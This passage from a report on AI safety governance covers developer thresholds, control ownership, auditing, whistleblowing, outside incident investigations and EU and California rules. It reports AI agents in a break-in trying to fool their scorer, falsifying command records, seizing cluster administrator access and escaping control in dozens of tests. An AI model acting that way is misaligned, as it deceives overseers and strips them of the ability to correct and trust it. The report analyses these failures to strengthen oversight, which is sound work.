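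Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to give early warning. If a model reaches an alert threshold but staff judge that it is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, they may update the threshold. Sometimes they will be right, since a test can turn out to be a poor measure of danger. But NASA also had reasons each time it accepted more damage to the space shuttle's O-rings, so someone outside the team should have to approve the change.

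OpenAI tested a fixed threshold in 2026. Its 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a model that reaches "Critical" ability in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, an unreleased model, Astra, came close to that threshold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold.

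The threshold had some effect, since OpenAI publicly placed its own model, Astra, in the most dangerous category it had defined. But OpenAI also judged when Astra had crossed the threshold and decided which safeguards would be enough to continue, and it was rewriting the rules at the same time. The Hugging Face break-in happened only a month before the pause and may have influenced the decision more than the threshold did.

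A workable compromise is to fix what triggers a decision and who must make it, but leave the outcome open. Crossing a threshold, or failing to rule out that it had been crossed, would automatically pause the work. To resume, managers would need a written case and approval from someone outside the project. That person might well accept Anthropic's argument about competitors, but managers could not do so on their own.

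### Controls with no named owner

Carlucci and colleagues, whose STPA study described a generic AI developer, also examined what developers' published frameworks leave out. They combined the frameworks with laws and other public documents into a description of how such a company governs itself, then checked whether every control had someone to carry it out and some feedback. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

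The documents describe monitoring, code review and limits on an AI agent's access in considerable detail, but they are much vaguer about who is in charge. They do not specify who carries out four control actions: maintaining the access policy; assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter; pausing, restricting or rerouting a system; and reporting incidents.

Similarly, the review found that the documents name the controls that restrict an agent's access, commands and working environment, but not who writes the policies those controls enforce. Suppose a company's software lets an agent visit only the websites on an approved list. Engineers add a site whenever a project needs one, and a reviewer checks each addition. If nobody is responsible for the list as a whole, it can grow from 10 sites to 400 without anyone asking whether the agent is still contained.

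The review also found one named authority to expand a model's use, by deploying it temporarily before an audit, but none to restrict it. At a company run this way, an employee who wanted to reduce risk would first have to find out whom to ask, even though the procedure for taking on more risk would be clear.

Carlucci and colleagues note that the missing roles may exist inside companies that have not disclosed them, so the finding does not show that any particular company lacks someone with the power to pause a system. The Hugging Face incident gives the finding some support. OpenAI said afterward that it was defining who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it, so at least one large developer had apparently not settled this clearly enough.

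Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a team even exists. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Publishing the job title responsible for each control would take a developer very little effort and would make such disputes easier to settle.

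### Internal audit and the three lines

Making someone responsible for a safeguard does not ensure that they do the job, so many banks and industrial companies use the "three lines" model to check. People in the first line build or operate the product and manage its risks. The second line oversees them by setting limits and challenging their decisions. The third line, *internal audit*, checks whether the first two are working. Its members are employees, but they report to the board instead of to the managers they examine.

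At the chatbot company, the safety lead and the reviewers are the first line, and a risk team is the second. The risk team requires reviewers to read at least 90% of flagged requests before the chatbot answers them, and it receives the daily count. An internal auditor picks 20 days at random and uses the server's own records to calculate the share of flagged requests that were read in time. If she finds three days below 90%, she checks whether the risk team noticed and what it did. If the team never noticed, that is a second fault, which nobody in the first line could have found.

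Auditors can also estimate how often people skip a rule. Suppose the company changed its filter 400 times last year, and the auditor examines 50 of those changes. If five lack the required second approval, the share among all 400 is probably between about 3% and 22%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the rule is not working and that the auditor should ask the engineers why.

The frameworks contain parts of this model. Anthropic has promised regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy and an outside review about once a year. It gave the unredacted text of its April 2026 risk report to an internal Stress-Testing Team and asked reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. However, its Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and receives reports of violations, so somebody else has to check the officer's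 work. Anthropic partly provides for this by letting staff report violations to an executive outside the officer's team and by also sending complaints about the officer to a board member.

The yearly outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. An auditor doing the same kind of review at the chatbot company could confirm that the safety lead had documented the strict filter setting and obtained approval for it, but would miss that the chatbot was answering 91% of dangerous requests. Auditors should also test some safeguards directly.

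The teams in all three lines can still hold the same false belief. In Irregular's tests, if a risk team and an auditor had relied on the same document describing the isolation, both would have wrongly concluded that the machines were offline. People in the first line may also take less care because they expect others to catch their mistakes. A company with ten employees cannot afford three separate teams, but it could ask an outside engineer to spend a day each quarter testing its two or three most important safeguards.

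### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who disagree with their managers are another check, and they often know about a problem before any auditor does. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

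The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, in the wrong way, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could break a real confidentiality rule while doing the work the company hired her to do. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the messages and the policy, and to know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff who didn't work on safety. Without that information, neither the dismissals nor the company's denial is good evidence of whether OpenAI punishes dissent.

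Dismissing a safety researcher can deter other employees from reporting faults, whether or not the dismissal was justified. Suppose 20 employees notice the same fault, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. There is an 88% chance that at least one will report it. If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one report falls to 46%. A company with a good reason for dismissing a safety researcher therefore still has to convince the rest of its staff that the dismissal was justified.

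A developer that works with outside evaluators should write down in advance what its researchers may share with them and who can approve more. It could also require a board member to review any dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect. Staff also need more than one place to take a concern. Under OpenAI's new process for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, researchers report to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Any employee can also use the company's general policy on raising concerns. Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, accepts anonymous ones and gives its board a quarterly update on them, including those it could not substantiate. Such promises are easier to rely on when the law also protects people who raise concerns.

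### Rules without a safety culture

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports on 12 major launches, resigned that same autumn. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the industry needs to examine its culture, not just rules and laws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he said OpenAI fixes problems only once they appear. He wanted AI developers to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where layers of protection and slow, careful planning keep an ordinary human error from becoming a disaster.

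The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length on thezvi, makes a stronger claim about rules than Robinson does. He argues that people determined to get around a rule will always manage to, so rules can work only if the staff also care about their purpose. NASA's launch constraint supports his argument, since the booster project's manager waived it before every flight.

But better rules could also have helped in that case, because the manager was waiving a constraint he had imposed himself. If a waiver had needed the signature of someone outside the booster project, a manager with the same attitudes would have found it much harder to keep flying. Rules about who decides can also change a culture over time, as people get used to answering objections in writing.

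Robinson says that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never, to his knowledge, met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely, running nuclear reactors without accidents or protecting the financial system. This is one former employee's recollection, and he may not have met everyone. Still, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" and said that practices adequate for the models of 2025 no longer prevent serious incidents. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, likewise concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It calls for stronger incentives and accountability, because better methods are of little use if companies do not adopt them.

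Others disagreed about how much of the old approach was a mistake. Robinson criticised "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and learning from the results. An OpenAI employee known as roon defended it as a great success because it is how developers would learn that further scaling had become too dangerous. Miles Brundage, who regrets having helped to spread the term, replied that it had given developers licence to release products with flaws they already knew about, which speeds up releases without anyone learning much. A company can apply his distinction to a single release by asking what it expects to learn that it could not have learned beforehand.

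A company's culture is hard to inspect directly, and the company can claim to have a good one without changing anything. A board could examine some of its effects by counting how many objections received a written answer last year and how many changed a decision, and by checking what happened to the people who made them. If nobody has objected to anything for a year, the directors should worry.

### Letting outsiders investigate

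After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let outside researchers examine some of what had happened, though no law required it to. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated over six days in July and August and published a 91-page report, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

In that time, the investigators found that most of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the software that would score them. People had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, but they had already worked out how to obtain those. Guarding the answers more closely would therefore have done little to stop them. The investigators also found that agents had falsified records of the commands they had run.

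It also mattered that the investigators were allowed to study only a limited period. OpenAI reported that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. This fell outside that period, so the public has only OpenAI's brief account of it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the published evidence does not rule out that agents set up lasting hidden copies of themselves inside the company, although he doubted that they did.

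Three people could not read thousands of pages of transcripts in six days, so they used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help. They saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but wrote that they could not rule it out and were not confident they would have noticed. If they had checked a random sample of the transcripts by hand, they could have estimated how often the model's summaries were wrong, but they might still have missed a few deliberate omissions in the most important places.

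The case shows that outsiders with a few days' access can correct important mistakes in the public account. It does not show how OpenAI would treat investigators it had not invited, or whether it would have agreed to the same access if it had expected worse findings. Uber, by contrast, could not set the scope of the NTSB's investigation.

Anthropic's policy sets some of the terms of outside review in advance. If the company heavily redacts a risk report involving its most capable models, it must give an almost complete version to at least one outside reviewer approved by the trust. The reviewer can have no financial interest in Anthropic, should publish comments within about 30 days and may criticise the company freely. The trust can also request a review at other times. But these reviewers examine a report that Anthropic has written. They would have to rely on the company for any facts it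 had left out, and it could not supply facts it did not know.

Developers could make similar agreements for investigating incidents before the next one happens. An agreement could let investigators choose the period they study, interview the staff who made the decisions and see the original records. It should also give them enough time, because six days is very little for an incident that developed over two months.

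## What process standards and laws require

A developer can limit what invited investigators see, and it can withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did. Standards and laws are harder to withdraw. Most of those that apply to AI govern process. They prescribe how an organisation must work (who has to check a design, for example) and let the company decide how the product should behave. Some are purely voluntary, and a few are binding law. Others are voluntary but *certifiable*, meaning that an outside body will inspect the company or its product and issue a certificate that customers can ask for.

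### Which rules bind, and from when

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic and software systems that keep equipment safe, such as the circuit that stops a press when a worker's hand gets too close. It is voluntary, though many industrial customers and regulators expect companies to follow it, and compliance can be certified. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers the policies, roles and reviews a company uses to manage its AI work, and is also certifiable. Its companion, ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), gives guidance on AI risk but sets no requirements, so companies can't be certified to it. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, is also voluntary.

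The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its best-known duties cover only "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit assessment and policing, and as of December 2026 they do not yet apply. Articles 9, 14 and 17 cover *providers*, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, and Article 26 covers *deployers*, the organisations that use it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation came into force six days earlier and moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and all four articles are in those sections.

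Providers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude have had separate duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance another way. The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers, and the July amendment expanded its enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

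California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has covered the largest AI developers since January 2026. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The state's Attorney General enforces it (Governor of California, 2025), with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). Two laws regulating auditors of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405, followed in September 2026.

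| Document | Status | When its duties apply | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary, certifiable | When a company adopts it or a customer or regulator demands it | Certifiers, and some industry regulators |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, certifiable | When a company adopts it | Certifiers, who can withdraw a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework | Voluntary guidance | When a company chooses | Nobody |
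| AI Act, Articles 9, 14, 17 and 26 | Binding for high-risk uses | December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly national authorities |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | Underlying duties since August 2025 | AI Office |
| SB 53 | Binding on large developers | Since January 2026 | California's Attorney General |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Audits optional; auditors must register | Registration compulsory from January 2029 | California's Government Operations Agency |

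### Searching for hazards

Nearly all these documents require or recommend that teams search for what could go wrong, which makes it harder for a team to consider only the dangers it already had in mind. IEC 61508, the strictest, requires engineers to analyse the hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, before they design the safeguard. The result determines how reliable the safeguard must be. Article 9 of the AI Act requires a "continuous iterative process" that covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse". ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment and a separate assessment of how the system could affect people and society. ISO/IEC 23894 and the "Map" part of the NIST framework recommend much the same work.

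Article 9 also requires providers to test a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". If a company had to decide beforehand what result would stop a release, it could not easily let good user ratings outweigh its testers' unease, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But the company still chooses the metrics, and OpenAI could have defined several beforehand without thinking to measure sycophancy.

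The EU code names four dangers that signatories must always examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. SB 53 only requires developers to look for catastrophic risk. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". This excludes harm that builds up across separate conversations, however many people it affects. The nearly 50 mental health crises that the New York Times found would not qualify, even if ChatGPT had caused all of them.

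None of these documents requires a company to use STPA or any other particular method. A team could therefore meet most of them with a generic list of hazards, if it recorded how it considered each one. Requiring a particular method by law would also be risky, because there is little evidence about which method works best.

### A responsible person who can do the job

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff". Signatories of the EU code must divide responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This division is close to the three lines model, and a company that applied it would notice if nobody owned a control. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its safety processes,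 but does not specify any roles.

Under the NIST framework, companies should assign responsibility for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is one of the controls for which Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner in developers' published documents. A company that had followed this advice would already have decided who could stop a test when an on-call engineer needed to know, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

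Making someone responsible for safety does little good if that person cannot do the work. IEC 61508 requires companies to establish and document that everyone with safety duties is competent to carry them out. Companies must require more competence when a failure would be worse or the design is new. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires evidence of competence, but it covers AI work in general and lets the company decide how much competence is enough. David Robinson recalled meeting no colleague at OpenAI who had run a reactor or kept aircraft safe. Under IEC 61508, an assessor would at least have asked what experience the company's safety staff had instead.

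The Act divides responsibility for human supervision of a running system between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that supervisors can understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign supervision to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements cover most of what the insurer's employee needed. The Act sets no minimum time per case, but a regulator could reasonably argue that allowing 72 seconds for a claim that needs six minutes is not the necessary support.

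Remaining aware of automation bias is a weak requirement, because doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically still followed planted errors. Article 14 is much more concrete about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until "at least two natural persons" have separately confirmed it. A rule this specific would have stopped Uber from removing its second operator. The insurer would probably have none of these duties, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI that recommends which claims to pay.

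### Independent assessment

IEC 61508 assigns each safeguard a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how much the equipment's safety depends on it. Higher levels require a more independent assessor.

| Safety integrity level | Least independent assessor allowed | If the design is new, complex or unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person with no responsibility for the work | The same |
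| 2 | A person with no responsibility for the work | A separate department |
| 3 | A separate department | A separate organisation |
| 4 | A separate organisation | The same |

The rules for AI contain nothing comparable, although the table would transfer easily. A frontier model is new, complex and unfamiliar almost by definition, so the stricter column would apply. For a test in which models run without their usual filters, the isolation would probably fall at level 3 or 4, since a failure can harm outsiders. Someone outside both Irregular and the developer would then have had to check the isolation.

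The standard's numbers apply less well to AI. For a safeguard in constant use, even level 1, the lowest, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. At its looser setting, the chatbot company's filter let through 428 dangerous requests a day, or about 18 an hour. If each counts as a failure, the filter's failure rate is almost two million times the level 1 limit. A technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), begins to extend IEC 61508 to AI but contains no requirements. It distinguishes AI that engineers can assess under existing safety standards, AI that needs extra methods, and AI for which no known methods are sufficient. It also describes designs in which a simpler, conventional safeguard supervises the AI. Volvo's automatic brakes could have been such a safeguard in Uber's car if Uber had left them on.

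The AI Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Under the EU code, signatories generally need independent outside evaluators, unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. NIST recommends using independent assessors or internal experts who did not work on the system.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement to address opposition to the bill (California Assembly, 2025). The final law instead only requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties.

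SB 813 does not restore the requirement. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in AI risk, but explicitly leaves developers free not to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also describes the framework as voluntary. A developer may pay an auditor at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. If somebody sues over harm from the AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which gives developers some reason to have one.

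AB 1405 covers anyone who audits AI for compliance with California law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe any deficiencies, how to correct them and the limits of the audit. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, sets deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the criteria for recognised auditors and 1 December 2027 for the register.

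An auditor can follow all these rules and still want to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In November, experts advising Newsom recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to developers. Assigning auditors would address the pressure more directly than any rule about payment, because a developer could not drop an auditor for being strict.

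### Written reasons

A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 must document which of the standard's 38 controls it uses and justify each one it omits. An auditor reads this document, but the justifications may still be poor. The controls are also broad, such as having a process for reporting concerns, rather than specific, such as testing whether a machine is offline.

Before releasing a model, a signatory to the EU code must explain to the AI Office why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. OpenAI's promise to record the same things closely follows the code's text. If a launch manager at the chatbot company had been required to write "this holds as long as staff can read the flagged requests," they would have identified the figure to watch when traffic doubled.

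Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also describe and justify anything it redacts from a published document, and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require a good justification. But if a developer weakens a safeguard because a competitor has done so, it must disclose that reason or risk violating the law's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

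These public reasons would also make it easier to compare changes that follow safety findings with changes that follow a competitor's move, as Barkett and colleagues propose.

### Controlling changes

IEC 61508 requires engineers to analyse what a change to a safety system could affect before they make it, then repeat every stage of the work that the change affects. Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications, and a substantial modification to a high-risk system generally requires a new assessment. A system on the market before the Act's new application dates mostly stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, which gives providers another reason to leave old systems unchanged. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to plan changes and to review the consequences of unplanned ones.

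Whether these requirements apply depends on what counts as a change. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and the developer's own framework defines what is substantial. One edit to Grok's system prompt altered the chatbot's answers to unrelated questions overnight, but it would probably not count as a substantial modification. ISO/IEC 42001 could cover such an edit if the company's change procedure included prompts and the code that supplies them.

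The documents also barely cover changes in circumstances, such as the growth in traffic that caused the chatbot company's strict filter to fail. Article 9 comes closest, because it requires providers to update their risk analysis with data from the system in use.

### Reporting incidents

If a failure meets the legal definition of a reportable incident, a company cannot quietly decide that it was unimportant. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

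The definition is narrow, covering theft of a model's weights and loss of control only if they lead to death or injury. A California Assembly analysis records that lawmakers had narrowed some reportable incidents to those causing actual harm. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also reports that the law sets a high bar.

The law's reporting threshold is high enough that the Hugging Face break-in may not have met it. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last part of the definition could have required OpenAI to report it. That part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Some agents did falsify records of their commands, but the deception must also happen outside a test designed to elicit it and show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's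 lawyers could argue in good faith that neither condition was met, so the definition would have been little help to an employee deciding on a Sunday whether the law required a report.

The EU code is stricter on this point. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning that the model was involved. It is less clear how this applies to an internal test, especially since one of the models in the Hugging Face case had not been released.

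Newsom's order of September asked for a definition that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents", specifically the recent ones. The experts' report in November also proposed cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, as CalMatters reported. The shorter deadline would help less than it seems to if it runs only from the discovery of an incident. In the Australian Medicare case, the agency waited 84 days to be told, and OpenAI was unaware of the breach for the first 54. A 48-hour limit would have shortened the wait by at most 28 days, and only if the law required OpenAI to tell the agency. SB 53 and the EU code provide for reports to the authorities but impose no general duty to warn victims. The NIST framework recommends informing those affected, but it is voluntary.

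Staff can also report problems. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they disclose a danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who tells METR about a problem would have to rely on company policy. The November report recommended extending the protection to contractors and former employees.

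### Which failures would these rules have caught?

Most of the documented failures took place where a suitable requirement was voluntary, covered something else or had not yet started.

| Failure | Closest requirement | Did it bind the company then? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's lone operator, 2018 | Competence and support for supervisors (Article 26); independent assessment (IEC 61508) | No. US guidance on safety plans for self-driving cars was voluntary |
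| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Tests against metrics fixed beforehand (Article 9) | No. ChatGPT was not a high-risk system, and EU duties for its models began in August |
| Grok's instructions, May and July 2025 | Control of changes (Article 17, ISO/IEC 42001) | No, for the same reasons |
| Claude's exposed reasoning, found in 2026 | Control of changes (ISO/IEC 42001) | Only by choice. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025 |
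| Irregular's open connection, 2026 | Duties divided clearly between company and supplier (ISO/IEC 42001) | Only by choice |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | A framework covering models that get around oversight (SB 53) | Yes, but OpenAI wrote the framework |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Telling the victim promptly (NIST) | No |

The Irregular case is the best match because ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control under which a company allocates responsibilities between itself, its partners and its suppliers. A good auditor would have asked who checked that the test machines were offline, and neither company would have had an answer. But the auditor would have had to pick that contract out of many, and one who asked only whether it assigned responsibilities might have accepted a clause making Irregular responsible for "secure testing".

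A management system certificate did not guarantee that Claude's reasoning would be kept from the scorer. Auditors check that the company has a process for changes and follows it, but they don't check what a particular scorer receives in a particular training environment, which is where the error was.

The Hugging Face break-in is the most informative case because binding law applied. SB 53, as published in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule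 of its choosing. OpenAI therefore had to consider the risk of agents escaping its control, but no law required it to stop a test when they did. If its framework had contained a rule to pause at the first escape, breaking that rule in May would also have broken the law, so a company that writes vaguer rules has fewer ways to violate SB 53.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in under older, more general law, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI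 over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has found.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways that produce far larger totals. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and an order to change the company's practices. The order could matter most, because it could turn general duties into specific requirements for OpenAI.

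### General words and hard judgements

The key requirements in these documents often depend on words such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "acceptable", so critics object that the rules do not settle the difficult decision. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgement. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier text of SB 53 noted that the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risk.

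The chatbot company could meet these requirements and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose it had to choose a metric in advance and picked "the filter flags at least 95% of dangerous requests". With the strict setting, it would score well on that metric and have a documented process and an accountable owner.

A law could specify the measure, but legislators would have to choose it years ahead for systems they have never seen, and they could easily choose the detection rate too. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this as an evidence dilemma, because acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. It describes SB 53 as a way for the state to collect evidence for later rules by trusting companies to design their own practices and then checking their claims.

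General wording is also more useful when an outsider can challenge how the company has applied it. An independent assessor who read "95% of dangerous requests" could ask what happens to a request after the filter flags it. Independent assessment would therefore add more to California's existing duties than anything else the state has left voluntary. The experts' recommendations would make it compulsory. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would have to pass these proposals.

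Some duties can be specific now with little risk of going out of date. A law could require a developer to try to reach the internet from a test machine before using that machine to run a model without safeguards, or to test its stop mechanism every month. A regulator could verify both from records.

### Rules that fall behind the models

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 mainly address "narrow" AI, built for one task. Under these standards, a company starts from the system's intended use. That works for software that reads mammograms, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer never thought of. Ziosi and colleagues add that newer safety practices at AI developers do not fully fit established risk management and may even undermine it,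 so both the standards and the developers' practices contribute to the mismatch.

Laws can also lag behind AI development. The amendment to the AI Act delayed duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months. The threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 could miss a dangerous model trained with less computation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. While narrowing the bill, lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust one of these definitions by regulation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that relying on the legislature is tolerable in California, which passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, but that a federal law would need an agency with the power to update it, because Congress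 can take years to make even widely supported changes.

The objection is strong against technical thresholds and lists of risks, but much weaker against most of the requirements in this section. Requiring an independent check of a critical safeguard makes as much sense for an AI agent as for a chemical plant. IEC 61508's failure rates make little sense for a language model, but its requirements for competence and independence would have been useful in Irregular's tests. Legislators can therefore put such duties in the law and leave thresholds and lists to a document that is easier to revise, as the EU has done with its code.

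California has also moved fairly fast. The experts reported about four months after the Hugging Face break-in became public, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. But a bill usually takes most of a year to pass and some months more to take effect, and developers will have released several new models by then.

### Developers as authors of the rules

Developers influence these rules by lobbying, and some of the rules also give them a formal role. SB 813 requires the state to consult working groups that include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors" as well as AI safety experts. Technical staff from companies also sit on the committees that write ISO and IEC standards. SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable, so the developer writes much of the rule it must follow.

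Lobbying has visibly weakened California's AI legislation. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI safety and had the state develop minimum standards. Lawmakers removed both provisions in August 2026. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed this but still argued that California's framework for auditors was premature. Lawmakers also dropped independent audits from SB 53, raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and narrowed some of its incident categories. An audit or a wider duty to report might well have exposed problems in 2026 that companies found late or by accident.

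Developers are still worth involving because they know things that nobody else does. An outsider drafting a rule on training environments before April 2026 would probably not have thought to ask whether the scorer could read the model's reasoning. Including engineers from competing companies also makes it harder for one developer to shape a rule to fit its own practices, though competitors share an interest in rules that cost little to follow.

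Independent experts are also scarce. After working on the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group moved to Anthropic, another joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers moved to OpenAI. These moves do not show that the report was biased, but a government that excluded everyone with past or future ties to developers would have few experts left to consult.

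It is more important to keep developers from judging their own compliance than to keep them from helping write the rules. A company's engineers can sensibly help write a rule that test machines must be offline, since they know how such machines connect. Someone the company neither chose nor pays should then check the machines. California's current laws let the developer decide whether to have an audit and, if so, choose and pay the auditor.

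## Whether standards and procedures reduce these failures

Paying an independent inspector is worthwhile only if inspections prevent failures, and nobody has properly measured whether they do in AI. Medicine and workplace safety have much better evidence, although it is mixed.

### The surgical checklist

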